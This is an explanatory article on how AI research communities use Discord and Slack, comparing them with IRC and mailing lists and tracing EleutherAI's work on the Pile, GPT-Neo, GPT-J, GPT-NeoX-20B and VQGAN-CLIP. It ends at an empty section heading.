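# Discord and Slack servers as open venues for collaborative AI research

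## What is a research chat server, and in what sense is it open?

A research chat server is an online community whose members plan, discuss and carry out research on a commercial chat platform. In artificial intelligence, the two platforms that matter most are Discord and Slack. Discord launched in 2015 and first became popular with people who play video games together. Slack launched in 2013 and is marketed mainly to companies as a place for teams to talk. Since 2020, volunteers, students and professional researchers have used both to train language models, study what happens inside trained models and run courses in AI safety. Conversations that people in a university laboratory would have in the corridor take place in writing, and on some servers anyone can read them live.

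The leading example is EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept under its control. EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff, and it still works primarily through its public server.

### How the two platforms work

On Discord, a server is a community, not a machine. Discord's terms of service describe servers as "digital spaces made up of different types of channels" (Discord, 2026). A text channel is a named, continuous stream of messages in chronological order, usually about one subject or project. There are also voice channels, but research groups may rarely use them. In *EleutherAI*, their account of working on the server of that name, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report that almost all research discussion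 there happens in text, apart from a few regular voice sessions such as reading groups. Members can discuss a side question without interrupting the main channel by opening a thread, a smaller conversation attached to one message or topic. Bots, which are small programs that post automatically, can use the same channels, for example to greet new arrivals or announce each change to a project's code.

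The creator of a Discord server always has access to everything in it. What other members can do depends on their roles, which are labels such as "moderator" or "project lead" with permissions attached. Every member has a basic role named @everyone, and admins can assign other roles and set what each role can do in each channel. Channel settings override server-wide settings, so a server open to everybody can still contain a channel that only three people can see.

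Slack's equivalent of a server is a workspace. According to Slack, an owner creates the workspace and recruits admins, and together they invite members and guests. Members can join any public channel, according to *Explore workspace level non administrative account types*, a training page from Slack's parent company, Salesforce. These public channels are visible only within the workspace, and Slack limits guests to particular channels.

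The first difference between Discord and Slack that matters for research is how people join. A Discord server usually admits people through an invitation link, which works for anyone who clicks on it. Discord's *Clarifying Server Types* distinguishes Friend Servers, where new links expire within 30 days, from Community Servers, where links never expire. The admins of a Community Server can therefore post a link on a website and leave it there for years. They can also apply to have the server listed in Discord's public directory, after which nobody needs a link. On Slack, a person more often has to invite each newcomer. At Dartmouth College, only a workspace's admins and owners can send invitations, according to the college's *Inviting Members and Guests to Your Slack Workspace*. They should invite anyone with a college email address as a member and everyone else as a guest.

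The two platforms also differ in cost. Discord is free for basic use, so volunteers can run a community of thousands without a budget. Slack has a free plan with no time limit, but it restricts how far back members can read, and Slack's *Getting started for workspace creators* lists guest access and custom rules for keeping old messages as paid features. A group that wants those features needs an organization to pay for them, and an organization that pays for accounts will generally want a say in who holds one. The person who started a Discord server controls it, and may be a student whom the other members know only by a screen name.

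One Discord account can join up to 100 servers, or 200 if its holder pays for the Nitro subscription. On Slack, one email address can join any number of workspaces, but each requires a separate account. A researcher already on Discord can therefore join a new community quickly and under the same username, a small convenience that matters a good deal to projects that depend on casual visitors.

### An afternoon in a project channel

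This example is invented. A volunteer group is training a small language model, and about forty people follow its project channel, of whom six write often. One afternoon, a member called tern asks why the training loss dropped overnight. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.) Another member, kelp, posts a plot with two curves. The loss on the training text shows a small, sudden drop at step 40,000, but the loss on a separate set of text, which the group keeps out of training as a check, continues as before. So the model has not really improved. Tern suspects the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and opens a thread to look into it. In the main channel, two other people start arguing about a conference deadline.

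At half past three, a newcomer posts for the first time after two weeks of lurking, or reading without posting. They ask whether the program that feeds text to the model keeps its place after a restart. The run had restarted at step 40,000 because a machine failed. Kelp reads the code and finds the bug. The program had gone back to the beginning of the dataset, so the model was scoring well on documents it had already seen. In the thread, tern and kelp decide to throw away everything since the restart, fix the program and resume from the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. A bot announces the change to the code, and kelp gives the newcomer a thumbs-up. By five o'clock, people in the channel are discussing the conference deadline again.

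Perhaps seventy messages remain, with one image and one link. They are an unusually frank record of how research happens, because they preserve the wrong guess about the learning rate, the times, and the handle of the person who asked the right question. The record is also messy, with the diagnosis in the main channel, the decision in the thread, and a quarrel about deadlines in between. No single message states both the problem and the remedy in a form that an outsider could follow. Six months later, a member will probably find the episode by searching for "restart" but not by searching for "loss ledge", because nobody typed those words. The code history will show that kelp fixed a bug. If the group publishes a paper, it may cover the whole afternoon in half a sentence, and the newcomer's part will be recorded only in the chat.

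Phang and colleagues compare a project channel to an informal newsletter, since members who aren't on the project drop by to read the updates and sometimes offer to help with troubleshooting.

### Who may read, write, find and reuse

Calling a server "open" can mean that outsiders can find it, or that they are allowed to read the discussion, write in it, or reuse its content. A server can easily be open in one of these senses and closed in another.

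EleutherAI's server was very open to readers. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone could join and that members could see every channel except a few for administration and moderation. They call this convention "public by default", meaning that a private channel is the exception and needs a reason. BigScience, the large collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, invited many researchers to take part but worked in a Slack workspace that, by the same account, non-participants could not enter. On servers in its directory, Discord also offers a "Lurker Mode", which lets visitors look around the public channels without joining.

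A server can let people read a channel without letting them write in it. Discord's *How to set up your servers roles for members mods admins* lists viewing a channel, sending messages and creating public threads as three distinct permissions, so an admin can set up a channel that thousands of people read and five people post in. Custom can limit posting in much the same way. EleutherAI draws no strong line on its server between employees, volunteers and collaborators from elsewhere, yet it asks people who have come to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

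Outsiders have had difficulty finding these discussions, though this is changing. Search engines index web pages, copying them so that people can look them up, but they have normally had no access to chat messages. Phang and colleagues call EleutherAI's discussions "publicly accessible and searchable", which is true for members using the search box inside Discord, but someone who has never heard of EleutherAI has not been able to find them by searching Google.

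Discord's *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover* sets out a policy that makes conversations in servers from its public directory easier to find on the web from November 16, 2026. Private servers and direct messages are excluded. According to TechSpot's *Discord will make some channels and messages searchable on Google*, each listed server gets a descriptive web page unless its admins refuse one. From mid-December, answers to questions in public channels can also appear in search results, though both admins and individual members can opt out. Only answers to new questions are eligible, so six years of earlier research discussion will not appear. A long argument over a plot may not count as a question with an answer. The search results will also hide usernames, so they won't show who wrote a useful answer.

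Small groups cannot list their servers in Discord's public directory, so a dozen people working on one paper could make every channel readable and still not appear there. Discord's *Enabling Server Discovery* requires a listed server to have at least 1,000 members, be at least eight weeks old and meet conditions on safety and activity. The server run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, is well above the membership minimum, with 3,682 members shown on its directory page.

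The word "public" is most misleading when it comes to reuse. Under Discord's terms effective December 15, 2026, members own what they post. Others may not use it without the writer's consent unless the law allows it, and nobody may scrape the platform (copy it in bulk automatically) without Discord's written permission. Unlike open-source code, a chat message ordinarily has no license stating what others may do with it.

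Researchers have collected Discord messages on a large scale. *Discord Unveiled* (2025) found 31,673 servers in the public directory, randomly sampled a tenth of them, and collected text messages from those 3,167 servers through Discord's API. *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2025) used public invitation links to enter servers, which it describes as fully compliant with Discord's terms, and published an anonymized set of messages on Zenodo, an archive for research files. The people who wrote those messages presumably expected other members to read them, but may not have expected them to end up in a dataset. Anonymizing the messages protects the people who wrote them, but in a research server it would also erase the evidence of who thought of what. Copyright does little to secure credit for an idea, because it covers a person's wording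 and leaves any reader free to use the idea.

### Chat compared with a forum, a repository and a paper

Researchers wrote things down in other places before they had chat, and most projects still use several at once. The times below are approximate.

| | Typical wait for a response | How long it lasts | What a reader can cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Seconds to hours | Until the writer, an admin or the platform removes it | A link that works only for people with access to the channel |
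| Forum post | Hours to days | As long as someone keeps the site running | A public web address for each topic |
| Code repository | Hours to weeks for a proposed change | Earlier versions stay in the history, and contributors hold copies | An identifier for each version, or a DOI if someone archives it |
| Paper | Weeks to months | Indefinitely, in a fixed version | A DOI or other permanent reference |

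A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that leads to a publication or file even if its web address changes.

Chat's advantage is speed. In *Discord is not Documentation*, the web developer Eden (2023) likes Discord for live help and for watching other people work and struggle in real time. He calls it "perfect for ephemeral communications" but does not consider it documentation. A forum is slower, partly because people write posts with a title and some context for readers who were not there. Forum software also does more to help those readers find posts. Discourse, a widely used forum program, by default publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages for search engines.

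A chat community also depends on a platform that another company controls. Discord reserves the right to delete content for any reason and warns that an outage or a change to the service may make content unrecoverable. Apache Doris, an open-source database project, lost its Slack community. The invitation page now sends visitors to Discord, with a notice that the Slack community was "removed due to a Slack-side issue" and that the project is waiting for Slack to resolve it. The project and its code did not depend on Slack, but the explanations users had exchanged in the workspace are inaccessible unless Slack restores it.

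Phang and colleagues did nearly all their research on Discord and praised the practice in their own account of EleutherAI, but none of the twelve entries in its reference list is a Discord message. Four are software releases with DOIs, and most of the others are papers. One is a tweet by Stella Biderman, a co-author, about a technique called rotary embeddings. Because outsiders can publish ideas from the server without attribution, Phang and colleagues try to correct the public record by citing their own tweets, and they give this one as an example.

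## What did open-source software learn from IRC and mailing lists?

Programmers had to deal with vanishing conversations long before AI researchers did. Anyone may read, change and share the code of open-source software, and the people who write it often live in different countries and have never met. From the 1990s, many projects relied on Internet Relay Chat (IRC) and mailing lists. IRC, which dates from 1988, carries live text conversations in named channels much like Discord's. A mailing list forwards each message sent to its email address to every subscriber, and open-source projects usually keep public web archives of their lists.

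### Quick questions in chat, decisions on the list

Open-source developers used chat for anything they wanted answered at once. *Studying the Use of Developer IRC Meetings in Open Source Projects* (Shihab, Jiang and Hassan, 2009) describes two ways they used it. An ordinary channel stayed open around the clock with no agenda, and people dropped in with questions. At a scheduled meeting, a chair led the group through upcoming releases, major bugs and the assignment of tasks. Developers took longer matters to the mailing list, where they could post a patch (a file of proposed changes to the code) and others could go through it line by line and object the next morning or the next week.

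The technology encouraged this division. An IRC network passes each message to the people connected at that moment and does not store it, as a commenter explains in MetaFilter's *Free as in dead* (2021). Anyone who was offline missed the conversation, so many channels had a logging bot that copied every line to a web page. These logs can be tedious to read. ircbrowse (2026) publishes one for a channel about the programming language Haskell, and six minutes of it from the early morning of May 18, 2026, show almost nothing but people's programs connecting to the network and one disconnecting. A project that wanted people to read about a meeting therefore had to write minutes.

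In *Why Slack is inappropriate for open source communications*, the programmer Cheney (2017) objected that even a perfect log shows absent people a conversation to which they can no longer contribute equally. He recommended mailing lists, forums and issue trackers (public lists of bugs and tasks, where each item has its own page for comments). People can use all of these without being present at the same time, and every discussion has a web address.

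The Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Apache web server and many other projects, requires its projects either to make technical decisions on public, archived mailing lists or to reflect them there promptly. Its *How to use mailing lists and other communication tools responsibly* puts this more strictly, saying "if it didn't happen on the list, it didn't happen." Under the formal policy, two developers may work out a solution on Slack, but one of them has to post it to the list.

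Apache recommends chat for quick coordination, helping new contributors and getting to know people. If a group on a video call agrees to delay a release by a week, Apache's guide suggests posting the agreement to the list and asking others to "confirm or object". This partly addresses Cheney's complaint, because people who missed the call can still stop the proposal. A few matters, including security problems and the nomination of new committers (people with permission to change a project's official code), stay on private lists.

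Apache also requires archives to be easy to use, with full-text search, searches by date and author, and permanent web addresses. The Apache Software Foundation's *Success at Apache* recommends tracking each decision under an identifier such as FOO-123, so that readers know which issue a message is about.

It is less certain whether projects follow the rule. In November 2025, Justin Mclean asked on an Apache mailing list whether and how projects in the foundation's incubator were applying it. JB (2025) replied that chat was "arguably the preferred communication channel today".

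### Who talked, and about what

Few projects archived their IRC meetings, so Shihab and colleagues studied two that did: GTK+, a library for building windows and buttons, and Evolution, the mail program of the free Linux desktop GNOME. The sample covered 167 meetings between 2004 and 2008, with 26,640 messages from 218 participants. Evolution's website was missing the logs for 2006, and only a summary survived for two GTK+ meetings.

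The meetings were open to anyone, but a few people did most of the talking. Shihab and colleagues ranked the participants in each year by number of messages, and the top fifth wrote about 80% of the messages in GTK+ and 83% in Evolution. The same people also kept coming back. To measure this, the researchers compared everyone's share of the messages in one year, P(x), with their share in the next, Q(x), using cosine similarity:

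ΣP(x)Q(x) / (√ΣP(x)² × √ΣQ(x)²)

The score is 1 if every person keeps the same share and 0 if nobody from the first year speaks in the second. In GTK+, the most active fifth averaged 0.81 and everyone else averaged 0.21. The most active group was still open to people outside the official core team, who made up 40% of it in GTK+ in 2008. That percentage is rough because the group had only around nine people.

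Participants already used multiple handles, which the researchers had to merge before they could count people. One participant appeared as jrb, jrb_meet and jrb_sick, among other names.

Mailing lists were less central than their reputation suggested. In *Communication in Open Source Software Development Mailing Lists* (2013), Guzzi, Bacchelli and colleagues examined the developers' list of Lucene, an Apache project that makes search software. They reconstructed 13,019 threads (a message and its replies) from 111,366 emails sent over eleven years. They then sorted 506 randomly chosen threads by hand, stopping well after new threads had begun to fit existing categories. Only 36% were about writing code, the list's declared purpose. Another 27% were about using the software, although the project told people on its website not to send such questions there. However, outsiders (people who were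 not committers) started two-thirds of the threads that offered code.

Much of the work had moved to an issue tracker called Jira. After Lucene adopted it in mid-2005, developers largely stopped sending patches to the list and submitted, reviewed and approved them in Jira. One developer asked others to coordinate in an email thread, then wrote again to say that he had meant the Jira issue. Jira automatically forwarded its discussions to the list, where they made up 63% of all email. In April 2010 the project also opened an IRC channel. Guzzi and colleagues found developers asking one another whether a discussion had taken place by email or on IRC, and they report that information was duplicated and lost. They studied only one project, but its members had trouble keeping track of discussions even with the Apache foundation's rule to guide them.

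A broader survey suggests that chat had overtaken lists by 2017. For *Poster: Communication in Open-Source Projects* (2018), Käfer, Graziotin and colleagues wrote a program to search the descriptions of 400 randomly chosen projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found newer chat systems such as Gitter and Slack in 13.25% of the projects and mailing lists in 7.2%. They concluded that chat was replacing lists, but one survey cannot establish this, since younger projects may never have had a list. The program missed 14% of the channels that a human reader found and sometimes reported channels that did not exist. It also counted the channels that projects advertised, which may not be the ones where they made their decisions.

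### When Freenode changed hands

Open-source projects did not need their own IRC networks because they could use Freenode. It began as a Linux support channel in 1995 and by 2013 was the largest IRC network in the world, according to Hackaday's *Freenode debacle prompts staff exodus, new network* (2021). Volunteers ran Freenode, but in 2017 the entrepreneur Andrew Lee acquired its domain name and other assets through a holding company. In their announcement of Libera Chat, former staff recall an assurance that Lee's company Private Internet Access would have no influence on operations. In early 2021, new advertising appeared on Freenode's website, and the head of staff resigned rather than explain it.

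That May, at least 14 volunteers resigned over what they called a hostile takeover. On May 19, some of them launched a rival IRC network, Libera.Chat. Lee disputed their account, saying he had given Freenode millions of dollars and that the staff had forced out their own head.

Projects began to leave, and Freenode's new management gave them more reason to on May 26, when it took control of about 700 channels, apparently because their descriptions mentioned Libera.Chat. Gentoo, which makes a version of Linux, lost channels it had not yet moved and called the seizure "an open act of hostility", according to TechRadar's *Major open source projects abandon Freenode following hostile takeover* (2021). Lee accused the former staff of trying to destroy Freenode from the inside and said splitting the community would only hurt users.

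The projects could debate leaving Freenode on their mailing lists, which Freenode's owner did not control. A contributor to the OpenStack mailing list (2021) urged colleagues not to let the matter "die in silence". On the Fedora mailing list, one participant objected that the channel seizures could not be the reason for leaving, because other projects had announced their departure before the seizures happened. The reply was that those projects had trusted the old volunteers but did not trust the new management to behave ethically. Both exchanges remain in the lists' archives, regardless of what happened to the IRC channels.

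Moving was fairly easy because IRC is a public protocol, so people could point the same program at another network. In Vice's *Major Internet Projects Are Leaving Freenode After Korean Prince 'Takeover'* (2021), Lee himself called this "what makes IRC great" and contrasted it with the lock-in of proprietary services. Before the resignations, Freenode had claimed 90,000 users. Within a week, Libera Chat had more than 16,000 online at once, and after a year it hosted roughly 950 projects and communities, according to its anniversary post. Libera Chat's *Annual Report 2025* lists more than 1,000 projects and about 150,000 registered users by the end of that year. A Discord community can't move this way, because its members' accounts and roles work only on Discord, and they can take with them only the conversations somebody has saved.

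To try to prevent a second sale, Libera.Chat's founders set the network up under a Swedish nonprofit association in which all staff hold equal stakes. The association publishes its meeting minutes and its accounts, which show a loss of about 2,000 Swedish kronor in 2025. *Monthly General Meeting, February 2026* records a plan to write a retrospective for the network's fifth birthday and a decision to redact one item, about April Fools' Day, from the public version of the minutes.

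Geerling recalls in *Freenode is dead. Long live IRC?* that, amid the upheaval, some IRC communities were planning a move to Discord or Slack while others considered Matrix, an open protocol that lets different organizations run connected chat services. After Freenode seized a general Linux channel more than 22 years old, the channel's community directed visitors to both Libera.Chat and a Discord server, according to Slashdot's *Also Leaving Freenode*.

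Libera Chat conceded on its first anniversary that IRC sometimes struggled to compete with newer tools on usability and features. Discord shows people what they missed while offline, without a logging bot. Matrix also stores history, as does Zulip, an open-source chat program that sorts messages by topic, and neither ties a project to a single company. Projects that cared more about being easy to find than about speed could choose a forum such as Discourse. Yet many of the best-known projects that left Freenode, including Ubuntu, Wikimedia and GNU, moved to another IRC network. The dispute weakened Freenode far more than IRC, and it does not by itself explain why later communities chose Discord.

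### Does the comparison with Linux hold?

Phang and colleagues place EleutherAI in this tradition. They compare its way of working to the development of the Linux operating system and repeat a maxim about it, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which means that if enough people look at a program, each mistake will be obvious to somebody. They argue that research in public gets the same built-in quality control, because onlookers can suggest improvements to ideas and papers as well as to code. As an example of people building on one another's work, they describe a notebook that EleutherAI shared publicly for running VQGAN-CLIP, a method for turning text into images. Other people produced many variants and improvements.

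VQGAN-CLIP is a good example, but it is software, so anybody could run a variant and compare the pictures. The analogy with open-source software also suits EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a toolkit that tests language models on a common set of tasks. Two people who disagree about which model does better on those tasks can run the harness to check.

Arguments about research are often harder to settle than arguments about code. A code repository records who made each change and when, and programmers attach automatic tests, small programs that check whether the code still works. If a change breaks a test, its author has to fix something, however persuasive they are in chat. But if someone in a research channel proposes that a certain group of neurons in a language model represents dates, no ready-made test exists. Somebody has to design an experiment, and the others may reasonably doubt that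 it was the right one. If the proposal changes over a week of discussion, the channel preserves everyone's messages, but nobody has marked which message improved the idea or which version the group now believes.

Onlookers are also less useful when answering a question takes more than reading. In the invented project channel, kelp could confirm the restart bug by reading the code. To learn whether a different learning rate would have produced a better model, someone would have to train the model again, and having many lurkers does not provide the computing time. A project can't count on feedback from all its onlookers either. If EleutherAI's channels resemble the GTK+ meetings, most of the feedback comes from a small group of regulars.

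Automatic tests cannot settle every question in an open-source project, such as the relative merits of C and Python, which GTK+ developers debated in 2004. Apache handles such questions with votes and rules for breaking deadlocks, and records the results on a mailing list. Phang and colleagues describe nothing comparable at EleutherAI, where members start projects themselves, recruit volunteers as they go, and expect newcomers to catch up by reading the chat history. Apache, by contrast, treats chat as ephemeral even on platforms that store it, and expects participants to post a summary elsewhere.

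Copying also affects researchers and open-source developers differently. Developers generally want other people to reuse their code, and the usual licenses require copies to keep the copyright notice. A researcher whose idea is copied may lose credit for it, a risk that Phang and colleagues accept in order to work in public.

Research communities on Discord and Slack have also had trouble with volunteers who lose interest, deliver late or never finish. Software projects have the same problem, but a stranger can find an abandoned patch in the issue tracker and run the tests to see what still fails. When a volunteer abandons an experiment, the code may remain, but the reasons for running it are somewhere in several weeks of chat, and the person who knew which results to trust may have stopped logging in.

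## How did EleutherAI's Discord turn conversation into trained models?

Despite losing volunteers, EleutherAI released a series of language models between March 2021 and February 2022, each the largest of its kind that the public could download. Its members built them in their spare time, on computers that companies lent them for free.

### A joke on someone else's server

OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The idea of building a public equivalent came up on the Discord server of Shawn Presser, who later supplied some of EleutherAI's training data. According to EleutherAI's anniversary post (2021), Connor Leahy wrote a message there about a paper that made training even larger models look almost possible. A member called bmk replied "this but unironically", and they began to plan. The post is a good source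 for names and dates, but it is affectionate, full of memes and reproduces only selected messages, so it may make the decisions look more spontaneous than they were.

Leahy had access to computing power that most hobbyists lacked. Google lends researchers its TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, through the TPU Research Cloud, and he still had a generous allowance from earlier work on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Nobody expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

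After filling Presser's text-AI channels with their plans, they opened their own server in July 2020 and named it LibreAI. Members soon suggested better names but hardly voted on them, so the organizers settled on EleutherAI, from the ancient Greek for "liberty". When Leahy announced the name, he also said he would delete a channel the group no longer needed, and gave people a few days to copy anything they wanted to keep.

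### The Pile, a dataset in pieces

OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so EleutherAI's members assembled their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an English-language collection of 825 GiB (nearly 900 billion bytes) drawn from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code. One source was the public logs of Ubuntu's IRC channels on Freenode, so support questions from an earlier generation of programmers became training material for models that people were planning on Discord.

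The work suited volunteers because each person could download a source, convert it to plain text and hand it over without waiting for anyone else. Travis Hoppe processed four sources, including the court opinions and a collection of philosophy papers. Charles Foster processed the patents, and Anish Thite processed the comments from the technology site Hacker News. Laurence Golding, a web developer who joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post, spent his first month scraping and cleaning data. He processed a large collection of web pages and wrote the program that removed duplicates. Leo Gao led the project and wrote the main code that combined the parts.

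Some decisions about what data to include were harder to divide. The group left out the US Congressional Record because it contained a large amount of extremely racist material, and it dropped a site of erotic stories after someone had already scraped and processed it. It kept Books3, about 101 GiB of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the rights holders had not authorized the host to post these books, but argued that training on them was fair use under US copyright law.

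The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021. Companies with far more computing power then used the Pile for models that EleutherAI could not have trained. According to CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, they included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, privately confirmed using the Pile. OpenAI had also helped with the dataset by giving its creators free credits to test GPT-3 on it.

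### Three releases and the companies that lent the computers

The records in this table have since been surpassed. In early 2023, The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* described then-current models as having hundreds of billions of parameters.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Computing | Largest at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 21, 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | Google TPUs | Public English model of the GPT type |
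| GPT-J-6B | Early June 2021 | 6 billion | Google TPUs | Public English model of the GPT type |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 9, 2022 | 20 billion | 96 Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave | Public English language model of any type |

The last column follows Phang and colleagues, whose claims depend on their exact wording. In the table, "the GPT type" means decoder-only models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Megatron-11B, a larger model of this type, was public before GPT-Neo, but Phang and colleagues leave it out because it performed worse than much smaller models. Black and colleagues could not get its released code to work. PanGu-α, with 13 billion parameters, also appeared in 2021, but it is a Chinese model and the column covers only English ones. Companies had built many larger models and kept them private. When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, it was the largest dense language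 model (one that uses all its parameters for every word) that anyone could download, but only the thirteenth-largest overall.

EleutherAI almost didn't release GPT-Neo. Members trained it with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library they found so awkward that Sid Black once posted "AGH I HATE THIS LIBRARY" in the chat. They thought of its two models as practice for something much bigger and left them on hard drives for several months. The response to the release surprised them, and by July 2021 people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

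The bigger project needed different hardware. On January 2, 2021, the day after the Pile paper appeared, Stella Biderman told everyone on the server that CoreWeave had agreed to supply enough GPUs (the processors most laboratories use for training) to build a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the model's weights for anyone to use, and distill the model, meaning train a smaller one to imitate it at lower cost. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI had already planned to publish the weights and distill the model.

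A global chip shortage then delayed the GPUs. The group eventually received twelve machines with eight GPUs each, and the final training run took 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. Scaling experiments, tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours. Even the donated machines did not provide enough computing power to try many settings at full size, so the group picked a learning rate between the values OpenAI had published for a smaller and a larger model.

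CoreWeave got more out of the arrangement than thanks. In its announcement, EleutherAI (2022) delayed the public download by seven days as a gesture to its compute donors. During that week people could already use the model through GooseAI, a commercial service from CoreWeave and its partner Anlatan, which CoreWeave advertised as up to 70% cheaper than OpenAI's. CoreWeave (2022) presented the launch as a joint release. Biderman's summary of the terms a year earlier had not mentioned a head start. A week is a small price for three months on 96 GPUs, but it was a price. (The name had been EleutherAI's own joke. In April 2021 bmk announced that the group was rebranding as GooseAI and would build a "Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine".)

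Google's motives were less clear. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, called it "quite mysterious" that Google was providing computing for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's reasons for releasing large models, but pointed out that EleutherAI had at least published its reasons. One was that people outside a few companies needed access to the models to do safety research on them.

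GPT-NeoX-20B was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. It averaged 49.3% on seven standard language tasks, compared with 54.0% for DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered, and 50.4% for FairSeq-13B, an open model smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. But on a wider set of 32 evaluations, Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq-13B on 22 and worse on four. EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not done so, and GPT-NeoX-20B was still its largest model in 2023.

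Although the code was public and the server had many readers, nobody noticed a mistake in the code until the training run was too far along to restart. The developers meant two parts of each layer to share one normalization step, which rescales numbers to keep training stable, but an oversight gave each part its own. The error proved harmless in later experiments on small models, but Black and colleagues still described it in the paper.

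### GPT-J from idle chips to announcement

Phang and colleagues describe how an EleutherAI project usually develops. A member wants to answer a question or build something, often because of a new paper or a loose end in an existing project. The member first tries it alone. If the early results attract interest, other members join, and once the plan is clear enough, the group can ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing power. The group may also get its own channel. When the work is finished, someone announces it to the whole server. Phang and colleagues mention no committee, and a project can end at any point because people stop working on it.

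GPT-J began because of a hardware delay in early 2021. The code for GPT-NeoX was nearly ready, but the GPUs had not arrived, and the TPUs from Google were unused. Ben Wang wrote Mesh Transformer JAX, a new program for training medium-sized models on the TPUs. It used JAX, a newer Google library that members found much less troublesome than Mesh TensorFlow. The citation that users copy still lists Wang as the program's only author.

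Other members knew about the JAX project about eleven weeks before its model was released. On March 21, Sid Black mentioned in the GPT-Neo release notice that the project was in the works "thanks to @Ben Wang and co", so anyone on the server could have asked about it or offered to help.

People helped with GPT-J in different ways, some of which had little to do with machine learning. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model's information page on Hugging Face, credits Aran Komatsuzaki with advice on experiment design and James Bradbury with debugging. Gao ran tests on the older models for comparison. Four people, two of them listed only as Kurumuz and Finetune, converted GPT-J to work with Hugging Face's software. Janko Prester built the page where visitors could try the model. He said he had discovered that machine learning engineers hate JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, and that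 this had been his way into some of the best projects he had worked on.

The model then trained on a large block of Google's TPUs, processing 402 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Training took about five weeks, according to InfoQ (2021).

In early June, Wang told everyone on the server that the weights were available and linked to the code, a web demonstration and a blog post by Komatsuzaki. The same message announced a new channel, #gpt-j, for questions and discussion. That channel was created after the model, whereas #gpt-neo had existed during development and was where Biderman sent people who wanted to join. Phang and colleagues were describing a habit, and members changed the order when it suited them.

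GPT-J performed nearly as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the closest to it in size. On a test called LAMBADA, GPT-J correctly predicted the final word of a passage 69.7% of the time, against 70.3% for GPT-3. It was slightly ahead on one of the three other tests and slightly behind on two. The GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own, and small differences in how people run such tests can change scores by as much as these gaps. Training GPT-J took about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used for the full GPT-3.

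A small core could do most of this because the problem was well defined. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, the Pile was finished, and the loss showed whether the model was improving. The server supplied idle hardware and people with unusual skills when they were needed. The contribution of the public discussion itself is harder to judge, since the acknowledgments list who helped but not which conversations led them to help.

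### VQGAN-CLIP, where the paper came last

The image project instead started with a notebook that people could use at once. A notebook is a web document containing code that readers can run. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits Katherine Crowson with the idea of combining two existing models. VQGAN turns a list of numbers into an image. CLIP, from OpenAI, measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

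The method starts with random numbers and lets VQGAN draw a picture, which at first is nonsense. CLIP compares it with the user's text. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the match, and VQGAN draws again. After about 400 rounds the picture usually resembles the description. Because CLIP's score for a single image is erratic, the program makes many altered copies at each step, cropped, flipped or recolored, and averages the scores. The quantity it tries to reduce is

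Loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) Σ Zᵢ²

The first term measures the mismatch between picture and text. The second sums the squares of the N numbers, Zᵢ, that produce the picture. Keeping these numbers small removes stray patches of texture, and α sets the weight of the second term. To edit a photograph, a user starts from it instead of from noise.

The method required no model training and ran on hardware that Google offered free through its Colab notebook service. Crowson and colleagues had made the method public by April 2021, and people with no connection to large laboratories could experiment with it immediately.

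A member called BoneAmputee built a bot, BATbot McHorse, that produced an image for anyone on EleutherAI's Discord server who typed a description. One request, "I love when it rains. So cozy.", took 8 minutes and 36 seconds. By July 2021 the bot had made more than 35,000 images, using GPUs that the language-model projects didn't need at the time. Everyone in the channel could see everyone else's descriptions and images, so good tricks spread quickly. A member called jbuster noticed that adding "3d render" to a description worked well and guessed that "unreal engine", the name of a program for making video-game graphics, would look even better. It did, probably because online captions that mention Unreal Engine tend to accompany polished pictures.

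The paper appeared in April 2022, about a year after the method, and covered considerably more than the original notebook. Daniel Kornis had added the second term in the formula, which replaced a slower technique, and Louis Castricato had worked out how to edit images and change only part of one. The paper also reported that other researchers had adapted the method to generate pictures from sound, that more than a dozen commercial apps offered it, and that people had used it over 10 million times on such sites.

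Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate how well images matched their descriptions. Over twelve descriptions, VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5 and the best competitor averaged 3.3. The researchers gave the competitors an advantage by picking the best of five images from each, while using VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt. But they wrote the descriptions themselves and tested only smaller public stand-ins for OpenAI's image models, because OpenAI had refused them access to the full versions. The adoption figures are better evidence that the method was useful.

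Although the method was popular, it went a year without a paper. Ryan Murdock had developed a very similar technique at the same time and posted about it on Twitter, but did not release it. Crowson and colleagues invited him to be a co-author, but he declined.

### Why groups left, and why the rest incorporated

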